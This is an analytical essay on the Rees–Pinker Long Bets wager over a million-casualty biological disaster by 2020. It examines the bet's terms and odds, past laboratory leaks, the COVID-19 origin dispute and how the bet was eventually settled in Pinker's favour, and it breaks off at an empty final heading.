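# The Rees–Pinker bet on a million-casualty biological disaster by 2020

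## What exactly did Rees and Pinker bet on?

The Rees–Pinker bet is a public wager between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker about whether a man-made biological disaster would strike by the end of 2020. In 2002, Rees predicted that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in a single event. Pinker bet against him in 2017. COVID-19 then caused more than a million casualties, but the winner remained unclear because nobody could establish whether the virus came from nature or a laboratory. Pinker won at the end of 2024 under a rule the two men adopted after making the bet.

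Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, was Britain's Astronomer Royal both when he made the prediction and when Pinker bet against it. Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, has written two books that document long declines in violence, poverty, illiteracy and disease.

### Long Bets and its rules

The two men placed their bet on Long Bets, a public register of long-range predictions and wagers. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, started it in 2002, and the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs it. The founders wanted people to answer for their predictions. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly explains that a public list would stop forecasters from forgetting their failures, and that recording their reasoning would sharpen it. According to Business Insider, Kelly traces the idea to his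 own $1,000 bet in 1995 against the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, who expected civilisation to be collapsing by 2020.

Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a prediction must run for at least two years, concern something of social or scientific importance, and come with a published argument. Publishing it costs $50. Anyone may challenge it with an argument of their own, but there is no bet until the predictor accepts the challenger and they agree on the stakes. Each side puts up the same amount, at least $200, and one side wins outright. The predictor's $50 fee counts towards their stake.

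Both bettors pay their stakes when they make the bet. The money is legally a donation to the Long Now Foundation, which invests it and keeps half of the growth to pay for the site. The stakes and the other half of the growth go to a charity that the winner names. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive at the end and agree.

### From the 2002 prediction to the 2017 bet

Rees's prediction was among the first on the Long Bets site. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), the feature that introduced the site to *Wired* readers that May, reported his prediction that bioterror or bioerror would lead to a million casualties "in a single event by 2020". Rees offered to stake $1,000 and named the King's College Chapel Foundation as his charity. The magazine listed his prediction among three still awaiting a challenger, alongside one on the Nobel Prize in physics and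 one on human lifespan, and asked whether anyone would risk $1,000.

Nobody accepted Rees's bet for fifteen years. The version that Pinker accepted in 2017 still requires a million casualties from a single event, but adds that they must occur within "a six month period starting no later than" 31 December 2020. The stake also fell to $400.

The smaller stake is easy to explain, since the $1,000 was an offer and the rules let the two bettors settle the final sum. The new wording is harder to explain. Rees (2021) gives no reason for it in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an essay he wrote with Pinker, and quotes the six-month wording as if he had wagered on it in 2002. My best guess is that it was meant to clarify "by 2020", which could mean before 2020 or before the end of 2020, and which sets no limit on how long a single event may last.

 

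Accounts also differ on whether the $400 was each man's stake or the total. In *Wuhan wager*, the science writer Matt Ridley treats it as each man's stake, which the loser would send to charity at the end. That does not fit the rules, under which both men had already paid. It also conflicts with Ahuja (2018), in *Reasons to be cheerless*, a review of Rees's book *On the Future*, which puts Pinker's bet at $200, the least that Long Bets allows. Two stakes of $200 make $400, so $400 was almost certainly the total.

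A third wording comes from Rees's 2003 book, published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. New York Press' *Smile!* (2014) quotes Rees as writing there that he staked $1,000 on the claim that by 2020 an instance of bioerror or bioterror "will have killed a million people". The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* also describes the bet as being on a million deaths. This is a harder target than the one on Long Bets, where people who survive a stay in hospital can count as casualties. If a disease puts ten survivors in hospital for every person it kills, a million casualties means only about 90,000 deaths. But the book's version has no six-month limit, so a slow epidemic could satisfy it without satisfying the Long Bets terms.

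### The terms, one by one

**Bioterror or bioerror.** Bioterror is the deliberate release of a disease agent to cause harm. Bioerror is Rees's own word, which he defines on Long Bets as something that has the same effect as a terror attack but arises by inadvertence, without evil intent. The definition does not mention laboratories, research or genetic engineering. The escape of an engineered virus through a faulty air filter is plainly a bioerror. The case of a scientist who catches an unmodified virus while sampling bats in a cave is less clear, because the infection is inadvertent and happens during research, but nothing has leaked from a laboratory. Rees and Pinker both say that the bet excluded natural pandemics, and that Pinker would not have taken it otherwise. They clearly did not mean to include a farmer who catches a new flu from a pig, although a very loose reading of "inadvertence"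 could cover that.

The casualties must come from a **single event**, so a hundred separate attacks with ten thousand casualties each would not win the bet for Rees. An epidemic that spreads around the world from one release presumably would, because all the casualties would have one cause, although the terms do not say so explicitly.

The bet uses the highest casualty figure from the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or "BPHS" (presumably a British public health body), which favours Rees. The total should "ideally" include victims who needed hospital treatment. It should leave out indirect deaths, such as that of a heart patient who cannot get a bed because the wards are full. These are only preferences, and if the health bodies count differently, the Long Now Foundation follows their method.

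The six-month clause has two natural readings. On the first, Rees wins if one event causes a million casualties within any six-month period that begins by 31 December 2020. On the second, the six months begin when the event does, so Rees wins only if the event begins by that date and causes a million casualties in its first six months.

The choice of window matters because epidemics grow from a handful of cases, so their worst six months are seldom their first. Ridley puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at a little over half a million by the end of June 2020 and at another 1.4 million by December. Counting deaths alone, the pandemic reaches the threshold with a sliding window, but not if the six months must start at the outbreak. Including hospital patients would make that shortfall much easier to close. Oddly, with a sliding window, an attack in February 2021 could also have won a bet about 2020,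 because a six-month period starting on 31 December 2020 runs to the end of June 2021.

The terms set a resolution criterion, an observable fact that the parties agree will decide the bet, for the number of casualties but not for their cause. For the number, they name the bodies whose figures count and give a rule for choosing between those figures. They don't say who decides whether an outbreak was a bioerror, how strong the proof must be, or how long to wait for it. The foundation had the power to adjudicate, but it would have had no standard to apply either.

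Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, recalls that neither man expected events to be "so causally ambiguous", and that they therefore saw no need for rigorous criteria. He calls the result a "too-vague-to-settle bet". The mistake is easy to make because people who imagine a biological attack tend to imagine one that everybody recognises as an attack. An accident may be harder to recognise, because those responsible may not know that they caused it, and may have good reason to keep quiet if they do.

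### What even money implies

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it. Suppose someone stakes $200 at even odds on Rees's prediction and gives it credence *p*. They gain $200 with probability *p* and lose $200 with probability 1 − *p*, so their average gain is $200 × (2*p* − 1), which is positive only if *p* is above one half. Taken at face value, then, backing Rees makes sense for people who think the disaster more likely than not, and backing Pinker for people who think it less likely than not. Pinker's side of the bet would have made sense for him even if he had put the risk at 40 per cent.

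Ahuja reports that Rees, in his 2003 book, put the chance of a single incident causing a million deaths by 2020 at 50 per cent. At that probability, an even bet would be exactly fair.

The charity arrangement raises the confidence a bettor needs. jefftk (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, calculates how confident a bettor must be before a long bet brings a charity more than the same money would in a donor-advised fund, an account that invests donations until the donor passes them on. At 7 per cent annual growth, $200 in such a fund becomes about $253 after three and a half years. The winner's charity on Long Bets gets about $450, because the foundation keeps half of the growth. The bettor therefore needs a credence of about 56 per cent to come out ahead. Over eighteen years, the same calculation gives at least 77 per cent. A bettor who shared Rees's 50 per cent credence in 2002 and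 cared only about the money should have given it straight to the chapel. With stakes this small, though, it is safe to assume that both men cared more about the argument.

The late acceptance matters far more, because by the middle of 2017 only three and a half years were left until the end of 2020. If the risk *r* is the same every year, the chance of no disaster in the eighteen years from 2002 is (1 − *r*)¹⁸. A 50 per cent chance of disaster over that period therefore gives *r* ≈ 3.8 per cent a year. The chance of at least one disaster in the last three and a half years is then 1 − (1 − 0.038)³·⁵, or between 12 and 13 per cent.

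The month of acceptance makes little difference, since a start in January 2017 would give about 14 per cent and a start in December about 11. Rees and Pinker's essay gives only the year. The title of the Long Bets page, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists it, dates the bet 2017–2020 and rounds its length to four years.

So the bet was fair to Rees in 2002, by his own estimate, but had become a poor one by the time Pinker accepted it. With a 12.6 per cent chance of winning, Rees's expected loss was about $150 on his $200 stake. Fifteen years without such a disaster were also some evidence that his estimate of 3.8 per cent a year had been too high. Pinker took on much less risk than a challenger in 2002 would have.

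Rees could reply that the yearly risk was never constant. He argued that the means to cause a disaster were spreading, which would put more of the danger in the later years. That would raise the chance of a disaster late in the bet, but not enough to make an even bet fair in mid-2017. If the risk had climbed in a straight line from zero in 2002 and still added up to 50 per cent by 2020, the chance of a disaster in the last three and a half years would have been about 22 per cent. A fair even bet would have required the risk to average about 18 per cent a year from mid-2017, nearly five times the constant rate.

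## Why did Rees expect such a disaster, and why did Pinker doubt it?

### Rees's argument

Rees expected a disaster because he thought so many people would be able to cause one. He wrote on Long Bets, in a passage that Ridley quotes in full, that with biotechnology advancing so fast, there would be "thousands – even millions – of people with the capability" by 2020. A few would be malicious, including organised terrorists and loners with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. Others would make mistakes, and a single successful attack or mistake would be enough to cause a disaster. He thought rules would not prevent this, because worldwide enforcement was no more likely than it is for drug laws.

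Rees's expectation depends mostly on how many people could cause a disaster. Suppose *N* people each have the same small chance *p* of causing one in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To reach the 3.8 per cent a year that Rees's estimate implies, a thousand people would each need a yearly chance of about 1 in 26,000. A million people would each need only 1 in 26 million. So Rees could think nearly all biologists sane and careful and still expect a disaster. But *p* probably falls as *N* grows, which weakens the argument. The first thousand people counted would be those who handle dangerous agents at work, but a group of a million would include people who have biology degrees and have never wanted to handle such agents.

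In a 2021 essay with Pinker, Rees gave two examples as evidence that the means to cause such a disaster were spreading. The price of sequencing a human genome had fallen from $3 billion to under $1,000 in about twenty years, and a Canadian team had rebuilt an extinct virus in 2018. Neither example shows that amateurs could do such work.

He also doubted that scientists could still police themselves as they did in 1975, when leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed not to do certain experiments. Researchers now work in far more countries and under more commercial pressure, and their equipment is small and has innocent uses, unlike the machinery for a nuclear weapon. The comparison with drug laws is imperfect, because millions of customers pay smugglers to break those laws and there is no such market for epidemics. But biosafety rules also need to be more effective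 than drug laws, since a rule that stops 99 disasters in a hundred still lets one happen.

Rees later argued that biological risk is like finance, where a single crash can wipe out years of steady gains, because rare extreme events make up most of the total. A long period without a disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety. For example, if an epidemic that kills five million people has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, such epidemics will kill an average of 100,000 people a year, yet about four in five decades will pass without one.

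The security technologist Schneier (2017), in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, raised a related objection to Pinker's data. The declines in violence that Pinker reports describe the average person with average technology, but the danger of an attack depends on "the most extreme person with the most extreme technology". Schneier thinks the decline in violence is roughly linear and the growth in this danger looks exponential, and he calls Pinker's optimism a bet that the two lines will not cross. Pinker could have accepted all of this and still taken the wager, since a danger that grows exponentially could still be low in 2020.

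### Are prophets of doom biased?

Pinker answered on Long Bets with five points, two of them about the people who make predictions. He says people judge a scenario probable if they can easily imagine it. They also see pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as naive, which rewards gloomy forecasts. Pinker blames these two biases for a series of failed predictions, including nuclear war between the superpowers, the "population bomb", wars over resources and the Y2K computer bug.

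These are reasons to lower a forecaster's estimate, but they don't provide a better one. Some of the failed predictions are also weaker evidence than others. The absence of a nuclear war may be partly due to luck, and the Y2K example is disputed. In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker notes that many countries and small businesses did nothing about the bug and had no trouble. Phil Torres, who writes on existential risk, replies in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* that a US Senate report credited about $100 billion of repairs with averting a crisis, even if perhaps 30 per cent of the money was wasted. Both could be right if those who did nothing had fewer old systems that could fail.

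The bias towards imaginable scenarios probably distorts the two halves of Rees's prediction differently. People may overrate attacks and underrate accidents, because a madman with a superbug makes a more vivid story than a worn-out filter or a mislabelled vial.

Pinker also thinks false alarms do harm. He argues that fear of a mythical "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion. Such harm is a good reason to be careful with warnings, but it doesn't affect whether a particular warning is true.

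### What had happened before

Pinker had the stronger argument, which relied on base rates, or how often a type of event has happened in the past. He argued that an extreme and narrowly defined disaster is unlikely if nothing like it has ever occurred. He gave three precedents: the Rajneeshee cult's poisoning of 751 people in Oregon in 1984, which killed no one; the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five; and a Soviet anthrax leak that killed 66. A million casualties is more than 1,300 times the number in Oregon, the largest of the three.

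Only the Soviet leak was an accident, but the bet also covered accidents, which have a much longer history. In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) count 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the wider community and 29 killed someone. The accidents in their case studies were much larger than Pinker's two attacks.

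| Event | Type | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine, United States, 1955 | Accident | 164 people severely paralysed, 10 deaths |
| H1N1 influenza, worldwide, from 1977 | Probably an accident | Up to about 700,000 deaths, disputed |
| Anthrax leak, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accident | 96 cases and 66 deaths by the Soviet count |
| Rajneeshee poisoning, Oregon, 1984 | Attack | 751 cases, no deaths |
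| Equine encephalitis, Venezuela and Colombia, 1995 | Possibly an accident | At least 100,000 cases, about 300 deaths |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Attack | 5 deaths |
| Brucella leak, Lanzhou, 2019 | Accident | 10,528 cases, no reported deaths |

It is uncertain whether a laboratory caused the 1995 epidemic. The researchers who had blamed one reconsidered after a genetically identical strain turned up again between 2000 and 2003, away from any laboratory that worked with the virus. Even if one did cause it, most of the victims would have counted as casualties only if they needed hospital treatment.

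Pinker's examples are also limited because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so a leak can harm only the people it reaches directly. The size of such events is a poor guide to how many people a contagious disease could harm.

### The 1977 influenza

The 1977 influenza epidemic is the most awkward precedent for Pinker. H1N1 flu disappeared from people in 1957, then returned in northern China in May 1977 and spread around the world, mainly among people too young to have been exposed to it before. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. A flu virus that had circulated in people or animals for 27 years would have changed much more, so somebody had probably kept it in a freezer.

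How the virus got out is disputed. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, judge that the epidemic was probably not natural. They consider a laboratory accident, a biological weapon and a trial of a live vaccine. Pielke, in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate*, says they find the vaccine trial most likely. The virologist Peter Palese gave this explanation some support in 2004, when he reported that a Chinese colleague, Chi-Ming Chu, had told him of trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to the live virus. Palese admitted that he had no hard evidence, and Chu had died in 1998.

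Soviet and Chinese scientists denied that a laboratory was responsible, and the World Health Organization ruled this out in January 1978. Pielke finds a strong consensus among experts that human error was responsible, but no official finding. A 2024 review, *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*, still names both a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial as likely origins.

Rozo and Gronvall conclude that a laboratory accident has probably never caused a global epidemic. The difference between a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial matters for laboratory regulation but not for the bet, because a vaccine trial that sets off an epidemic is still a bioerror under Rees's definition.

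Whether it was big enough is less clear. Pielke gives about 700,000 deaths worldwide, while Dhawan and colleagues note that estimates vary widely and that the illness was mild in the young. One American estimate put the death rate at about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of seasonal flu. In a world of about 4.2 billion people, that rate would mean roughly 210,000 deaths. Even then, the total would reach a million casualties if four people were hospitalized and survived for each person who died, though not necessarily within six months.

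So Pinker was probably wrong that nothing of the kind had ever happened, and the evidence was available at the time. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, a 2006 paper, had already attributed the 1977 epidemic to likely human negligence. It also notes that experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 had urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from a different H1N1 strain.

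Counting the 1977 flu roughly doubles the estimated chance of a disaster but leaves it low. Laplace's rule, a standard one for sparse records, puts the chance of an event in the next year at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of events in the past *n* years. For the 72 years from 1945 to 2017, that gives 1.4 per cent with no event and 2.7 per cent with one. Over the three and a half years that Pinker's bet had to run, the chance is about 5 per cent without the 1977 flu and 9 per cent with it, so Pinker had much the better side of an even bet either way. The starting year is arbitrary, and an earlier one would lower both figures.

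Near misses are harder to count. In 2005 a supplier of test kits accidentally sent laboratories in 18 countries a flu virus that had stopped circulating in 1968. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004, and one person died. Rees could cite these incidents as proof that containment keeps failing, and Pinker could cite them as proof that escapes usually die out. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute had the same problem. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams and the institute, they disagreed over whether to include suspected leaks and failed attacks, and most counted only events that would have met the question's own threshold.

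### Attackers and accidents

Pinker's remaining two points apply only to attackers. He argues that few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would have daily bombings and mass shootings, and that fewer still have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug". He also argues that complicated plots tend to go wrong through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance.

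This is good evidence about attacks. Bombings and shootings take far less skill than a biological weapon, so their rarity suggests that few people want mass murder for its own sake. Rees partly agrees, since he expects governments, and terrorists with a specific aim, to avoid a weapon whose spread they can't control. That leaves the deranged loner with expert training, who has no accomplices to betray him but also none to make up for gaps in his skill. Rees answers that even one such attack is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

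Murphy's law supports Pinker's doubts about bioterror, but it also supports Rees's worry about bioerror, because the mishaps and incompetence that ruin a plot also cause accidents. A careless researcher need not wish anyone harm, and already has the training and access. In 2003 a student in Singapore caught SARS while working on a different virus, because the SARS virus had contaminated the samples. The Lanzhou leak began when a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant. Since the bet covered both bioterror and bioerror, Pinker needed another reason to think accidents unlikely, and of his five points only the base rate provides one.

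### How much can thick tails tell anyone?

Both men accept that epidemics and wars have a thick tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but far from impossible. Rees infers that most of the danger comes from these extremes. Pinker argues that the mathematics shows that such events are possible but not how likely they are, because the few data points at the extreme end are too scattered to fit a curve to. He regards any stated probability, such as one in a thousand, as a report of the forecaster's own confidence.

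A simple calculation supports him. In a power law, a common model of thick tails, the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵅ. If attacks follow a power law, then among those with at least 751 victims, the number in the Rajneeshee attack, about one in 150 will reach a million casualties if α is 0.7, and about one in 49,000 if α is 1.5. The handful of past attacks is too small a sample to show which value is right.

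But this point also counts against Pinker, because he can't call the tail negligible if nobody can estimate it. Torres makes a practical version of this reply, arguing that knowing very bad things can happen is enough to justify spending modest sums on preventing them. Pinker's position is stronger as a view about the wager, where he only needed the probability of a disaster to be below one half, than as a view about how much to worry.

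### Torres's criticism

Torres complains more broadly that Pinker lists the biases that increase fear but leaves out those that reduce it. One of these is an observation selection effect. Nobody would be alive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so people always look back on a history without one, however dangerous the world has been, and may underestimate the risk.

The point is sound for extinction, which is Torres's main subject, but it barely applies to the bet. A million people were about one in 7,500 of the world's population in 2017, so almost everyone would survive to record such a disaster. Concealment is a bigger problem at this scale. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. A list of known accidents may well be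 incomplete, though it is hard to see how anyone could hide a million casualties, even if they could hide the cause.

Torres also cites an informal survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent. This is weak evidence about a million-casualty outbreak, because the estimate covers extinction from all causes and the respondents came from a self-selected field.

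Torres also accuses Pinker of quoting scholars out of context. Pinker replied by email to a shorter article in which Torres repeated the charge. He said that he had used the quotations as apt phrases, without attributing his own conclusions to the people he quoted, and that Torres had not answered his arguments. The email doesn't discuss the selection effect. The dispute over quotations concerns Pinker's scholarship and doesn't affect his odds on a biological disaster.

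### What other forecasters have said

In 2018, in *Pandemic series* on the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony asked whether there would be a devastating bioterror attack by 2025. The median estimate from 131 forecasters was 15 per cent. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 0.8 per cent among superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, and 3 per cent among specialists in biological risk. Both groups expected fewer than one laboratory escape that killed a thousand people or more by 2050. Only seven specialists finished the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly from people already worried about such risks.

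The forecast that most closely matches the bet comes from Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, they asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent. Over eighteen years, that annual rate comes to about 5 per cent, a tenth of Rees's estimate for 2002 to 2020. The experts' figure is surprisingly low. If the 1977 flu killed over 100,000 people and came from human error, that one event in the eighty years since 1945 gives a rate of 1.25 per cent a year. The experts must either doubt that account of the 1977 flu or think that laboratories have become much safer.

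Their median rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached this level by April 2025, so 1.5 per cent is the more relevant figure. The experts also thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, they put the risk at 1.25 per cent, or 0.4 per cent if companies secured their models and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

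*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate estimate from the research centre GovAI, covers only lone attackers. It puts the yearly chance that one of them causes an epidemic at 0.15 per cent, rising to perhaps 1 per cent with AI that helps more science graduates make pathogens and plan attacks. That increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

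## How did COVID-19 affect the bet, and how was it settled?

### When the casualties reached a million

COVID-19 caused more than a million casualties in 2020, although too slowly to meet the narrowest reading of the terms. The World Health Organization (WHO) was one of the three bodies whose figures counted. Governments had reported 508,055 deaths among 10,357,662 confirmed cases by 1 July, according to WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020). WHO's count of deaths had reached 1,815,433 by about 2 January 2021, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Coronavirus [COVID-19]* (2021). About 1.3 million of those deaths were therefore reported in the second half of the year, slightly fewer than Ridley's 1.4 million.

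| Period in 2020 | Confirmed deaths | Confirmed cases | Surviving hospital patients needed to reach a million casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 508,055 | 10.4 million | 491,945 |
| July to December | 1,307,378 | about 72 million | none |

Deaths alone therefore reached a million between July and December. WHO's *Weekly epidemiological update* (2021) reports 76,000 deaths in the last week of the year. Counting back from the year-end total at that rate places the millionth death since 1 July in the first week of December.

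Deaths in the first half of 2020 fell 491,945 short of a million, but counting hospital patients as casualties would have closed the gap if 5 per cent of the confirmed patients who had not died needed a hospital. The actual share was very probably higher, because most countries had too few tests in early 2020 to use many on people with mild symptoms. But the WHO's daily reports gave only cases and deaths, and the bet's terms treat the inclusion of hospital patients as an ideal, not a requirement. If only deaths counted, and the six months began with the outbreak, Pinker could have claimed victory without addressing whether the virus came from a laboratory.

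Rees and Pinker wrote in 2021 that the pandemic had been "far more devastating than the threshold event" Rees had in mind. Neither man used the six-month clause to dispute the count.

The only remaining question was what had caused the pandemic. Both men held that a natural pandemic did not count, and Pinker recalls that they "quickly agreed" that a laboratory origin would mean Rees had won. This settled a point the terms had left open, but they still had no rule for what to do if nobody could establish the virus's origin.

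The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020), published while the bet was still running, says that no such disaster had happened "so far" and rejects claims that the virus was a bioterror attack on China. It does not consider the possibility of an accident, and it leaves the official decision for later.

### Putting off the decision

Rees and Pinker discussed the result by email in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then favoured the view that the virus had passed from animals to people without a laboratory's involvement, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed at once that they could not dismiss the possibility that an altered coronavirus had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a research centre in the city where the outbreak began. They decided to wait for clearer evidence.

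Settling the bet would have been easier. Rees had always hoped to lose, and Pinker hoped to win. They also wanted to complete what they called an "adversarial collaboration", in which scientists work together to resolve a disagreement, and they knew that keeping the laboratory theory open might bring accusations of anti-Asian racism. Pinker gave up more than Rees did, because he could have cited the expert consensus and claimed the win. The new arrangement didn't define "clearer" or set a date, so the bet now had no deadline, as well as no test for the cause.

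When Rees and Pinker described these events in the *New Statesman* on 16 June 2021, they thought the delay had been wise. They wrote that the consensus had "unravelled" in the previous month, citing an article by the science journalist Nicholas Wade, calls for openness from the senior US health official Anthony Fauci, and President Biden's request on 27 May for an intelligence report within 90 days. They also said that most experts still considered a zoonotic origin more probable.

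They also warned that the bet "may never be settled", given the scientific uncertainty and the secrecy of the Chinese authorities, but they saw some comfort in that. Proof of a leak would give people someone to blame, and public anger might turn against science and lead to regulation so broad that it slowed work on other diseases. Rees seems to have kept this view. Ridley recalls that when he congratulated Rees on his victory, Rees replied that he hoped nobody would ever find out what had happened in Wuhan.

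Two weeks before the joint essay, a column in The Star, *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021), called it "already clear" that Rees had won, citing a Johns Hopkins University count of 1.8 million deaths in 2020. That count shows only that the disaster was big enough, which neither bettor disputed. A more careful UnHerd commentary from the same year noted that the bet's term had expired, but that nobody could settle it without knowing whether the virus had escaped from the Wuhan institute or come to people from bats.

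### The rule of 2022

The bet got a new deadline in 2022. According to Ridley, the two men agreed that Rees would win if at least two of eleven listed public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that COVID-19 had more likely than not begun with a laboratory leak. Otherwise Pinker would win. The list, as Ridley gives it, consisted of:

- the WHO;
- the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC);
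- Public Health England;
- the European, German and Canadian health agencies;
- the Chinese, Hong Kong, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean health agencies.

The rule came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The question opened on 19 February 2020, three weeks before the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, and attracted 588 forecasters.

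This date does not fit easily with Pinker's account, in which he and Rees waited "until" Metaculus set up a forecast with a criterion and a deadline. The question was nearly a year old when they first put off the decision. A likely explanation is that Metaculus changed the question's wording or deadline after it opened. The blogger ctwardy (2021), writing in March, describes a Metaculus question, then more than a year old and with about 3,000 forecasts, on whether the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan. This was apparently an earlier form of the same question. The median forecast was then 15 per cent and had not gone above 30 per cent in the previous year.

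By the end, the forecast had fallen to 1 per cent. With the deadline approaching and the agencies still silent, the chance that two of them would speak in time was bound to fall towards zero, whatever had happened in Wuhan. The low forecast therefore does not mean the forecasters had almost ruled out a laboratory origin.

Ridley wrote about the bet in the *Spectator* of 7 December 2024, a little over three weeks before the rule's deadline. He thought Rees deserved to win but predicted that Rees would lose. Pinker replied with a letter to the magazine confirming the use of the Metaculus criterion. He said that scientists' duty to keep adjusting their confidence in a claim as information comes in had conflicted with the bet's need for a fixed criterion and a deadline. He accepted that his victory would not resolve the scientific question.

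No two agencies made the statement, so the question resolved as No, which means Pinker won under the 2022 agreement. Ridley's article and Pinker's letter appeared before the deadline, so they can't confirm that the foundation paid Pinker's charity. Neither names the charity.

### Was it a good way to settle the bet?

The rule had advantages over waiting for clearer evidence. Anyone could read it, it had a date, and a third party with no stake in the outcome decided whether the agencies had made the statement, so neither Rees nor Pinker had to judge his own case or persuade the other. They also agreed on it about two years ahead, before either could be certain of the result. Without such a rule, the foundation could have held the money indefinitely, because Chinese authorities control much of the evidence that might settle the matter.

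The rule that Rees and Pinker adopted produced an answer, but a similar Metaculus question did not. *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) concerned a possible origin in a Hubei laboratory and had a deadline of 1 June 2022. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous in December 2021, when the community forecast was 37 per cent. A rule about official statements can therefore fail in much the same way as the original bet if it is unclear which statements count.

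The main weakness of the settlement rule was that Pinker won if health agencies stayed silent, because Rees needed two of them to say that such an event had happened. A default like this is normal, since anyone who predicts an event loses if it does not happen, but it works best when the event would be obvious. If terrorists had killed a million people with smallpox, health agencies would certainly have said so, and their silence would have been excellent evidence that no such attack had taken place. Their silence about the origin of COVID-19 is much weaker evidence that the virus did not come from a laboratory, because they could easily have stayed silent even if it had.

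Several agencies on the list were never likely to make a statement. A Chinese government agency had good reason not to blame a Chinese laboratory. Public Health England closed in October 2021, before the two men adopted the rule, so it could help Rees only if a statement from its successor counted. Ridley dismisses the WHO as obedient to China and blames "bureaucratic inertia" for the silence of most of the others. That explanation is needlessly harsh, because national health agencies exist mainly to track and control disease, and few have the means to investigate a laboratory in another country. There was little reason to expect the health agency of Canada or Singapore to publish a probability.

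A more symmetrical rule would have required two agencies to favour the same origin before anyone won. Ridley expected none of the eleven agencies to state a probability either way, so under that rule the bet would probably have remained open after 2024. Rees and Pinker chose a rule that was sure to end the bet over one that was fair to both sides.

That choice seems inconsistent with their decision in January 2021 not to let Pinker win on the basis of an expert consensus for a zoonotic origin. Under the 2022 rule, he could win even if no agency favoured a zoonotic origin. In return, Rees got two more years for new evidence to appear, though his chances were poor. If they were close to the 15 per cent that forecasters gave in March 2021, he accepted terms that made Pinker the favourite by more than five to one. He may not have minded, because he wanted to lose the bet.

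The rule also depended on agencies' statements rather than the virus's actual origin, so it could have wrongly favored either side. Two agencies might have endorsed a laboratory origin for political reasons, or on evidence that later proved wrong, and Rees would have won even if the virus had come from an animal market. The rule's wording was also narrower than the bet. An epidemic that began with a scientist sampling bats might count as a bioerror, but hardly as one that "originated in a laboratory".

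The choice of agencies probably mattered more than the date. By early 2023, the FBI and the US Department of Energy both favoured a laboratory origin, so Rees would have won if the rule had accepted any two US government agencies. He would still have lost if most US intelligence organisations had to agree, since Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) also resolved as No.

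Rees would still have lost if the deadline had been slightly later. Klepper (2025), in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported an assessment that the agency released on 25 January, less than four weeks after the deadline. But the CIA had low confidence in its conclusion and was not on the list of health agencies. That June, a WHO advisory group found that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported a zoonotic origin, as its members recount in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

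Other people have settled bets on the virus by what third parties believed about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* describes a $250,000 bet that its writer won in 2026 because polls of superforecasters had not shifted towards a laboratory origin. The writer admits that the bet was at least as much about how rarely people change their minds. Pinker's win likewise depended at least as much on how rarely health agencies make such statements.

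### Why Pinker could expect to win and still suspect a laboratory

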